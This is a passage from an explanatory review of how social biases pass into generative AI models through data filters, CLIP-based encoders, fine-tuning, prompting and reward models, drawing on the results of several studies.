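Translating captions into English can reduce the skew that comes from language. *No Filter* (2024) compares encoders trained on English pairs with encoders trained on translated pairs from around the world, after quality filters had screened both sets. The worldwide set raised accuracy on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from many countries and income levels, from 46.1% to 48.3%, and lowered accuracy on the standard ImageNet benchmark from 67.0% to 66.3%. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), however, translation improved performance only if the filter ran again on the whole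 pool of translated captions, because filtering the original captions had discarded many pairs that translation could have saved.

More elaborate filters may also strengthen stereotypes, but the evidence is limited. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 CLIP models for associations between groups and pleasantness. The choice of training dataset predicted bias better than the model's size or design did, and bias was highest in models trained on data that a neural network had selected. However, the datasets differ in many ways besides their filters. The bias measure also combines race, gender and age with harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, so a model that learned all associations better would score higher.

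### OpenAI's matched models

Before training DALL·E 2, an image generator introduced in 2022, OpenAI built classifiers to filter violent and sexual images out of the training data. It started with a few hundred examples of each category and added more that people labelled. OpenAI set the cutoffs to catch nearly all of the bad images, even if that meant losing many good ones, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the company's content rules.

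To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men. The additional skew counts as inherited bias because it appeared only when OpenAI used the filters.

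OpenAI suggested that the filters might remove more images of women than of men because the dataset may show women in sexual contexts more often, and because the classifiers may be biased. Caption word counts supported the idea that the filters affected women more, as filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

These cuts are too small to account for the outputs on their own. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share for "woman" afterwards would be

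0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) = 0.478, or about 48%.

If women made up only 20% of the chief executives in a dataset, the same cuts would reduce their share to 18.6%. Something else must have contributed to the change from "more men than women" to almost no women.

The filters may have removed a larger share of the women in pictures of executives than in pictures in general. A caption such as "CEO of a software company" contains neither "man" nor "woman", so the word counts would miss this. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that the gender balance of such pictures matters. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, they labelled the apparent gender of people throughout LAION-400M, then had Stable Diffusion draw thousands of roles and other social categories. The share of women in the images whose captions named a category explained about 64% of the variation in how often the generator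 drew women for it. OpenAI did not report this share for "ceo". Since most of the removed images were harmless, they could have included ordinary portraits of businesswomen, but that is a guess.

Amplification by the generator could also explain the gap between OpenAI's two models. Many image generators use a technique called guidance, which pushes each output towards what is typical for the prompt and reduces variety. If most executives in the data are men, guidance can make nearly all of them men in the output. Guidance could have affected both models, so it explains the gap only if it can turn a small difference in the data into a large one in the images. Girrbach and colleagues also suggest that amplification, or indirect links between words, might account for the bias that their simple comparison leaves unexplained.

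Chance may also have contributed. OpenAI gave no image counts and described only one prompt, which it presumably picked because the change was easy to see. The word counts make the direction of the effect believable, but its usual size is unknown.

### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI then tried to undo the skew without putting the explicit images back. Its example was a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If filters remove 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Counting every dog photograph twice during training restores the balance.

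Real images rarely come with such convenient labels, so OpenAI estimated the weights as follows:

1. Sample equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset.
2. Train a classifier to predict which of the two datasets an image came from.
3. For each image in the filtered dataset, divide the predicted probability that it is from the unfiltered dataset by the probability that it is from the filtered one:

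   weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

4. Multiply the image's training loss, the error that the generator learns to reduce, by this weight.

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one left after filtering counts four times. Statisticians call this weight a density ratio. In the example with pets, a dog gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 and a cat gets (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

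The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that learned the filters' exact rules would give all the surviving images equal weights, since they all passed. OpenAI therefore trained a very simple classifier on embeddings from a small CLIP model, so that it would learn broad categories of images instead. This made the correction dependent on CLIP. If CLIP's embeddings do not distinguish a group well, the classifier can't detect that the filters removed too many images of it.

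OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and its outputs on the biased examples became much more like those of the unfiltered model. In the weighted data, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions were both within 1% of their original levels, which is a useful check because the weights came from the images alone. Rebalancing the remaining images undid most of the change even though the explicit images were still missing. This supports the view that the loss of women's images caused the additional bias.

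However, reweighting does not remove the bias already in the unfiltered data. Its target was a model trained on that data, and that model already drew more men than women as chief executives. OpenAI described biases in the original dataset as a separate and harder problem. Reweighting also cannot bring back a kind of image that the filters removed completely.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images in the next version and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, partly to gain training data and partly to reduce the bias against generating women. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. This doesn't show how much the looser filters contributed to the tendency to draw women, because OpenAI changed other parts of the system too. The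 company also had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to specify a wider range of people, which can change who appears in an image without changing what the generator has learned.

### Filters for attractive images

Aesthetic filters predict how much people would like a picture. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied the best-known one, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. It is a small network that uses an image's CLIP embedding to predict a rating from 1 to 10. The founder of LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the datasets, built it by himself and used his own taste to decide how to combine the ratings it learned from. About 60% of the rated images came from an English-language photography contest site. AI enthusiasts rated the others, usually with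 one rating per image.

In a dataset of about 1.2 billion images, Taylor and colleagues compared captions above and below a score of 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality. Captions that mentioned women were more likely than average to be above it, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The researchers also scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, with these results for some of its departments:

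| Department | Images | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 |

Taylor and colleagues see a Western bias here, with an exception for Japanese prints, which Western collectors have long admired. They also recognise that much of the effect may come from a preference for flat, realistic pictures over photographs of objects. Greek, Roman and European sculpture scored about as badly as African and Islamic art. Among paintings, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted city scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Pablo Picasso. Even a preference for realism has cultural consequences, since a training set limited to top-scoring images would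 contain almost nothing from several of the museum's collections.

The predictor's response to skin tone is less clear. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) lightened and darkened the skin in portraits without changing the rest of each picture. On 54 computer-generated portraits, the LAION predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On 210 real photographs, it gave the highest scores to pictures close to the originals, lowered them for changes in either direction, and scored lighter skin only slightly higher than darker skin. Changing the brightness of the background instead of the skin lowered scores by a similar amount, so the predictor seems to respond mainly to altered pixels. The experiment did not vary hair or facial features, so it can't rule out a racial preference based on those. The opposite results for generated and real portraits show that an audit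 using only generated faces can get the direction of a bias wrong.

Filters for sexual content and filters for beauty can therefore have opposite effects on the number of images of women. A pipeline that uses both might keep a normal number of these images but change which women appear in them, and counting captions would not reveal that change.

These filters remain in use. In *HiDream-O1-Image*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report screening their training images with LAION's aesthetic predictor and a CLIP-based detector for sexual content, although their generator no longer needs a separate text encoder such as CLIP. The pipeline in *BlendFusion* (2026) can apply CLIP similarity and LAION's aesthetic scores to computer-generated training images. Video developers use similar filters. *Kairos* (2026), a system that models the physical world through video, drops clips that score too low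 on a CLIP-based aesthetic predictor. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) averages aesthetic scores over the frames of each clip, using a predictor based on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. It applies stricter cutoffs as training moves to higher resolutions.

A stricter cutoff can widen the relative gap between two groups' pass rates, even when their average scores differ only modestly. Suppose the scores of two groups of images follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A cutoff at the higher group's average keeps 50% of that group and 31% of the other, a ratio of 0.62. Raising the cutoff by one standard deviation keeps 16% and 7%, a ratio of 0.42. If later training stages use stricter cutoffs, an audit of the first stage would understate the disparity in the last one, where the model learns fine visual detail.

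## Pretrained encoders and base models reused inside generators

Developers rarely train every part of a generative model from scratch. An image generator may contain a text encoder that another company trained years earlier, and most chatbots begin as a base model. Whether such a part passes on its biases depends a good deal on what developers do with it next. If they freeze it, meaning they use it without further training, its associations stay the same and the rest of the system builds on them. Further training may overwrite the old associations, but often doesn't.

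### How a prompt becomes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It learned to remove noise from images, and it makes new ones by starting from pure noise. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, describe how a prompt steers this process:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, c. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP for this and leaves out the half that handles images.
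2. The generator starts with random noise, z.
3. It estimates the noise in z twice, once without the prompt and once with c, and combines the two estimates:

   noise = noise(z) + s × [noise(z, c) − noise(z)]

4. It subtracts a small part of the result from z, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until a clear image remains.

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the estimate, and s is the strength of the guidance. At s = 1, the generator uses the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate everything the prompt contributes. If the embedding for "firefighter" pulls the picture towards men as well as helmets, stronger guidance exaggerates both.

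The words of the prompt affect the image only through the encoder's output, c, so a bias in the encoder can carry into the image directly. The image also depends on what the generator learned from its own training images, and *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing the denoising settings can change the bias of the images without retraining.

### What CLIP associates with whom

*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota et al., 2025) lists studies in which CLIP linked pictures of Asian people with alienating words, pictures of women with traditionally female occupations, and pictures of young people with crime. CLIP was more likely to match darker-skinned people with non-human labels. It also matched pictures of female astronauts more closely with a caption about "a smiling housewife" than with one about an astronaut.

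These findings concern how CLIP matches pictures with words, whereas Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. But in *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) found gender bias in that encoder's embeddings of occupations, much like the bias Bolukbasi and colleagues found in word2vec eight years earlier.

A single bias score for a version of CLIP can be misleading, because bias varies with the kind of picture. Ramos and colleagues measured 29 versions, which differed in design and amount of training, on a set of photographs of people and on subsets of similar photographs. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures containing guitars. The versions' gender bias on the whole set correlated moderately with their bias on watermarked pictures (a rank correlation of 0.59) but not with their bias on pictures of sport (−0.01).

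When CLIP does the final task by itself, its biases carry over directly into the results. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-Based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate and colleagues, 2025) compares bias in the embeddings with bias in retrieval, where software ranks pictures or captions by how close they are to a query. Ghate and colleagues found that bias in the embeddings did affect the results. This is roughly what one would expect, since the same distances are used to measure the bias and to rank the results. Ramos and colleagues point out that the study did not test what happens after further training changes the embeddings.

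The same thing happens when developers use CLIP to evaluate generated images. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image fits its prompt, is based on the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. For the prompt "doctor", Kuchlous and colleagues found that pictures of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than pictures of female ones. For "nurse", the pictures of men scored 0.061 lower. A generator that produced only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than one that produced equal numbers of men and women in each role, so a developer who relied on CLIPScore could mistake a successful correction of gender bias for a loss of quality. Kuchlous and colleagues suggest comparing each picture with "male doctor" and "female doctor" separately and keeping the higher score. In their tests, this score stayed roughly the same whatever the gender ratio.

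### A proof about biased prompts

Kuchlous and colleagues also proved that a strongly biased prompt embedding leads to unbalanced images. The proof uses total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The distance is 0 if a generator produces each image equally often for two prompts, and 1 if the two prompts never produce the same image. If each gender should make up at least a share v of the images for "nurse", the generator counts as balanced when the distances from "nurse" to "man nurse" and to "woman nurse" are both at most 1 − v.

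The theorem needs two assumptions. One is smoothness: if two prompt embeddings lie a distance d apart, the generator's noise estimates for them differ by at most L × d, for some fixed number L. The other is that images for "man nurse" and "woman nurse" hardly overlap, so the distance between them is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number below v/2. The argument then runs as follows, for an embedding of "nurse" that lies within d of "woman nurse":

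1. By smoothness, the noise estimates for "nurse" and "woman nurse" never differ by more than L × d.
2. Over a denoising period of length T, these differences add up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) of at most T × (L × d)².
3. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a total variation distance of at most √T × L × d. If d is no larger than ε / (√T × L), the distance is at most ε.
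4. "Man nurse" is at least 1 − ε away from "woman nurse", so by the triangle inequality it is at least 1 − 2ε away from "nurse".

With ε = 0.1, for example, the distance from "nurse" to "man nurse" is at least 0.8. If men should make up at least 30% of the nurses, the distance must be at most 0.7, so the generator fails the test.

Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that an unbiased prompt embedding is necessary for balanced images. This seems to me to overstate the theorem, which rules out only embeddings extremely close to a single group.

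They acknowledge that the required closeness is "extremely strong". An embedding of "nurse" can be somewhat closer to "woman nurse" than to "man nurse", which is the usual kind of bias, and still be far from meeting the threshold. A generator can also learn to respond sharply to small differences between embeddings, which makes L large and the threshold even smaller.

### A test with balanced images

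To test milder bias, Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch. They used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 training pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. For the prompts they used the word2vec embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied. In that embedding, "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man" (cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.26), and "philosopher" is closer to "man" than to "woman" (0.29 and 0.18). They then generated 170 images per prompt, discarded the unclear ones and sorted the rest by apparent gender.

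| Prompt | Usable images | Women |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 109 | 59.6% |
| person | 139 | 50.4% |
| philosopher | 130 | 44.6% |

The shares differ from 50% in the predicted directions, but the samples are small. A generator with no bias would produce a share as far from 50% as the one for philosophers more than one time in five, and as far as the one for nurses about one time in twenty. It would produce a gap as large as the one between nurses and philosophers only roughly one time in forty.

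The experiment also lacks a second model trained on the same pictures with an unbiased embedding. Comparing the two models would have measured inherited bias directly, and it would have been fairly easy because Bolukbasi and colleagues had already published a method for correcting this embedding.

Even at face value, 60% women is a mild skew compared with OpenAI's filtered model, which drew almost only men as chief executives. This suggests that training on balanced pictures can limit much of an encoder's bias. However, a model that makes 64-by-64-pixel images from single-word embeddings is only a rough guide to how Stable Diffusion behaves.

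### Auditing Stable Diffusion part by part

Friedrich and colleagues looked for gender bias separately in Stable Diffusion's training data, its text encoder and its output. The data had no labels for occupation or gender, so they collected over 1.8 million images from LAION-5B that closely matched descriptions of more than 150 occupations, and used a classifier to label the apparent gender of the people in them. Their standard for fairness was equal representation. According to Kuchlous and colleagues' summary of the result, the bias in the generated images reflected both the direction of bias in CLIP's embeddings and the imbalances in the training data.

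An audit like this can't measure how much the training data and the encoder each contribute. CLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from captioned web images, so the data and the encoder are biased in the same direction. The audit also identifies occupations using a model that scores how well text fits an image. If that model tends to match photos of female astronauts with the word "housewife", it will miss some of the women in male-dominated jobs and make the data look more skewed than they are.

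Kuchlous and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found only a mild correlation between the gender bias of a profession's embedding and the share of men in its images. They too used a CLIP model to sort the images by gender.

Changing one part and leaving the others alone gives better evidence. Kuchlous and colleagues cite two studies that altered only the prompt embeddings and got more balanced images. But this doesn't prove that the encoder caused the imbalance, because shifting a prompt's embedding towards women would also offset a bias that the generator had learned from its training images.

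Fair Diffusion, Friedrich and colleagues' method, works this way and does not try to repair the encoder. It adds a term to the noise formula. For "firefighter", the method randomly chooses whether the term pushes each image towards "female" and away from "male" or the reverse, in a proportion the user sets. This needs no retraining, but someone has to decide which prompts need it and which groups to consider.

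### The bias transfer hypothesis

Further training changes a model's parameters, so its old biases need not survive. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the claim that stereotypes a model picks up in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on particular tasks after fine-tuning. Researchers call the pretrained model "upstream" and the fine-tuned one "downstream".

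The early tests are indirect evidence about generators because they mostly used classifiers fine-tuned from models such as RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in missing words.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that bias correction could persist through fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech on half of a dataset, with a penalty for relying on words that name groups, such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned it on the other half without the penalty. On sentences built from templates, a measure of uneven false alarms across groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for a model trained without the penalty in both stages. On the dataset's own examples, the improvement was small, from 37.4 to 34.3. Applying the penalty during the final training lowered the scores much further, to 4.8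 and 18.7. Jin and colleagues report that the benefits of early correction also carried over to other datasets and tasks, though less reliably when they tried to correct several biases at once.

Steed and colleagues got a more discouraging result. They altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to identify people's occupations from online biographies or to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the biographies, almost none of these changes made a difference to the model's bias. After they removed bias from the embeddings, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to label a surgeon's biography correctly if it used "he" rather than "she". A model fine-tuned from random parameters, without pretraining, had nearly the same pattern of bias across the 28 occupations as the pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93).

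This last result is strong evidence of shared-cause bias. If a model without pretraining acquires the same disparities, the fine-tuning data are enough to produce them. Upstream and downstream bias correlated in the ordinary pretrained model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, but Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to associations shared by the pretraining and fine-tuning text. In their statistical analysis, a 10% rise in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative success on them. Reducing upstream bias as much as the correction did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

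Pretraining still mattered when Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of identity terms, such as "gay" and "Jewish", from the toxicity data. The model without pretraining lost its usual pattern of bias, but the pretrained model kept it almost intact (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern). It still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because people so often use it as an insult on the web. So although fine-tuning data can introduce a new bias, deleting a subject from those data doesn't remove a bias the model learned in pretraining.

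These findings conflict less with those of Jin and colleagues than they first appear to, because Steed and colleagues corrected the embeddings directly, whereas Jin and colleagues corrected the model by training it on a related task. That training is a kind of fine-tuning, and Steed and colleagues see its success as support for their view that fine-tuning can partly overwrite earlier bias.

### What further training leaves alone

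Why would an old association survive when every parameter is free to change? Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain it with a very simple classifier, which scores an input x by computing w · x, where w is a list of learned weights. Each step of fine-tuning adds some multiple of a training example to w. After fine-tuning on examples x₁ to xₙ, the weights are therefore

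w(new) = w(old) + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

If a feature v is at right angles to every new example, which roughly means that none of them contains it, then each product v · xᵢ is zero, so v · w(new) = v · w(old). The classifier responds to the feature exactly as it did before, however long the fine-tuning lasts.

Salman and colleagues saw much the same thing in large neural networks, which are more complicated. They planted a bias in ImageNet by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs. They trained a model on the altered dataset, then fine-tuned it on other image sets without the squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused mistakes. The effect was weaker when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only its last layer.

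They then scattered squares over the new training pictures at random, so that a square no longer predicted anything. Retraining the whole network now removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it fully. Similarly, a model with a more natural bias, associating men with old age, still had it after they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women.

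Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They compared a model pretrained to tell men from women with models pretrained on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned every layer to recognise features such as earrings or bags under the eyes. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gendered model produced more bias for only 4 of 11 features. The difference disappeared with about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender.

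Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Raising this to 30% in the fine-tuning data left accuracy unchanged and cut the gap in false positive rates between women and men from 0.46 to 0.27. At 40%, the gap fell to 0.05 and accuracy dropped slightly.

The same approach worked for objects that are rare in pretraining data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models to recognise household objects from around the world on 128 images, 10% of them from the Dollar Street collection. A model pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on more diverse images. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20% increased the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%.

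Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. Freezing explains only some of the difference, since the yellow square still had an effect after Salman and colleagues retrained every layer. The effect disappeared when the new data included squares that contradicted the old association. The result of deleting identity terms in the study by Steed and colleagues fits this explanation too, because a dataset that never mentions gay people contains nothing to correct what the model already associates with them.

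Rebalancing worked well for Wang and Russakovsky, but when Steed and colleagues also rebalanced the biographies by pronoun, the pretrained model's bias barely changed. This may be because equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies still describe men and women in different words. The results could also differ because one study used text and the other used images, as nobody has tested the two approaches on the same task.

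### Prompted and instruction-tuned models

Most people who use a language model never fine-tune it. They prompt it, perhaps with a few examples, and its parameters stay the same, so one would expect its biases to stay much the same.

Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested this with 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. They measured how much more often a model linked the pronoun to a given occupation when it was male than when it was female. They did this once using the probabilities that the model assigned to each continuation, and again after asking it a multiple-choice question. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, extended the work to other groups and to more ways of prompting. Some of the results for gender, averaged over 40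 occupations, were:

| Model | Bias without a question | Bias when asked | Bias when asked, with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 28.2% | 27.1% |

(A fourth model, Mistral 7B, has the same published figures as Llama 3 8B in every column for questions without examples, which is probably a copying error.)

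Across occupations, bias before prompting and bias after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The pattern of bias therefore stayed similar, although the table shows that its size can change a great deal. Llama 3 70B was less than half as biased when asked a question, but it still leaned the same way on the same occupations. Correlations were as high for age but lower for some other groups, such as nationality (0.42) and sexual orientation (0.47).

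Asking the models to be fair made little difference. A request to promote gender equality lowered the bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 25.8%. A method that first replaces gendered terms with neutral placeholders lowered it to 5.7%, but the original pattern of bias remained strong in Mistral and Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues found no prompt that worked consistently across models and groups.

Sivakumar and colleagues also compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the two versions. Instruction tuning evidently left most of the pattern unchanged. They rightly make no claim about causes. The biases follow American employment figures, and even unrelated models can rank occupations in much the same order, as word2vec and GloVe did. The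 language models they tested all date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those people use now.

These results differ from earlier ones partly because many older studies used one kind of test before fine-tuning and a quite different one afterwards, which makes a correlation harder to find. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) traced mismatches between the two kinds of test to social biases in the training examples and their labels. Mackraz and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same measure before and after fine-tuning.

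### Ten versions of CLIP, one language model

Ramos and colleagues studied a case between freezing and retraining. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use a small trainable connector to convert an image encoder's embeddings into a form that a language model can use. Ramos and colleagues chose 10 of their 29 versions of CLIP, with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and attached each one to Microsoft's Phi-3 language model. They trained only the connector, using the same data and settings for all ten systems.

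They then tested whether more biased versions of CLIP produced more biased systems. They measured bias as unequal performance across groups and as a tendency to link groups with particular outputs. The tests covered two tasks, answering questions about pictures and writing captions. The combinations of measures, tasks and groups gave 28 correlations. Most were weak, and none reached the usual standard of statistical significance. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. When a version of CLIP performed better on lighter-skinned people, the system built on it did not reliably do the same.

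Ramos and colleagues think this happened because the systems became alike. To check, they compared how the different versions of CLIP arranged the same pictures, both before and after the trained connectors. The average similarity between versions rose from 0.940 to 0.994. In their view, every connector has to adapt to the same frozen language model, so the differences between encoders mostly disappear, along with the differences in bias.

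This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence against inheritance than it looks. With only ten systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate correlations. The systems also shared their training data and language model, so Ramos and colleagues can't tell which of the two made the connectors converge.

More importantly, the study compares versions of CLIP with each other, and none was free of bias. If all ten versions passed on the same bias, the finished systems would be equally biased and the correlation could still be zero. Ramos and colleagues do show that choosing the least biased CLIP from a list does not reliably produce a less biased system.

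### Where to correct the bias

The results of Ghate and colleagues and of Ramos and colleagues seem to conflict, since CLIP was frozen in both studies. They probably differ because retrieval uses CLIP's embeddings directly, while the systems that Ramos and colleagues built fed them through a trained connector, which could learn to keep some differences between embeddings and discard others.

Stable Diffusion resembles the second case, because the whole denoising network learns from images after the encoder is in place. The network can compensate for a biased encoder if its training images are balanced, as the small model of Kuchlous and colleagues mostly did. But their theorem shows that a smooth generator can't treat two prompts differently if their embeddings are nearly identical, whatever images it learned from.

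If the encoder is frozen, developers can correct the prompt embeddings, balance the generator's training images, or steer the output as Fair Diffusion does. Replacing the encoder, or omitting it as HiDream-O1-Image does, removes CLIP's influence on prompts, but not the influence it may have had through filtering the training data.

When a model will be trained further, the fine-tuning data are usually the best place to start reducing bias, because they are much smaller than the pretraining data and developers know what the finished model is for. The new examples should include the affected group or feature and contradict the association the model learned earlier. Leaving that group or feature out as a precaution may preserve the bias.

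Correcting a base model makes more sense if most of its users will only prompt it or will fine-tune it on very little data. The correction could also help reward models that developers build from the base model. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend this kind of correction but did not correct a base model and measure the effect on prompted answers, so its benefit is still a reasonable guess. CLIPScore is a poor choice for testing a corrected generator that already depends on CLIP.

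## Reward models and bias passed between training stages

Developers use reward models to correct a chatbot's behaviour. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and it also learns the preferences of the people who supplied its training examples. There is good evidence that reward models keep some of the associations their base models learned in pretraining, but far fewer studies have traced bias from the reward model into the finished generator.

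### How a reward model steers a language model

Developers usually proceed as follows:

1. They collect preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x and two answers, one of which a person (or sometimes another model) has marked as better.
2. They take a language model and change its final layer, so that it outputs a single score r(x, y) for an answer y instead of predicting the next word.
3. They train it to score the preferred answer higher. Most use the Bradley–Terry loss, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability:

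   loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

4. The language model they want to improve writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from where it started.

The loss in step 3 depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt would not change the loss, so scores for different prompts need not be on the same scale.

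Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that step 4 approximates:

new probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp(β × r(x, y))

A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. For any two answers to the same prompt, the formula becomes

new odds = old odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

Suppose a base model continuing a story about a nurse uses "she" twice as often as "he", so the odds are 2:1. If the reward model scores the "she" version 0.5 higher and β is 1, the new odds are 2 × e^0.5, or about 3.3:1. The share of stories with "she" rises from 67% to 77%.

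A base model's bias can therefore enter twice. It sets the starting odds, and it may also produce some of the difference in reward if developers build the reward model on the same base model. A neutral reward model would leave the odds at 2:1. To make them even, a reward model would have to score the "he" version 0.69 higher.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. This training still starts from the probabilities the base model assigns to different responses.

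### "Freedom" and "love"

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. They had each model score a long list of possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then used a dictionary developed by psychologists to identify words related to agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family").

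For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43), which psychologists would call a medium effect.

Both families had more words about communion than about agency among their ten top-scoring words, but the gap was wider in the Gemma-based models. These averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. A second dictionary, of moral terms, also showed differences between the families. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Most of these differences did not reverse cleanly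 for the worst thing.

Comparing ten reward models from a handful of developers can't establish that the base model causes the split, because the reward models also differ in their training data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at small Gemma and Llama language models that had not yet been turned into reward models. They found the same split in the probabilities these models assigned to the words, in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

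They also used the steering formula in reverse. If a reward could turn Gemma into Llama, that reward would have to be high wherever Llama gives a word a higher probability than Gemma does:

implied reward = log(Llama probability / Gemma probability)

The implied reward is determined only up to a scale and a constant. Christian and colleagues also weighted it by the average of the two models' probabilities, so that words neither model would produce did not dominate. Of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward as an answer for the greatest thing ever, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

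### Retraining on identical data

Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The source of the pairs made little difference, but the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

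That figure is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its difference from the others persisted after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models also differed greatly from each other after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too.

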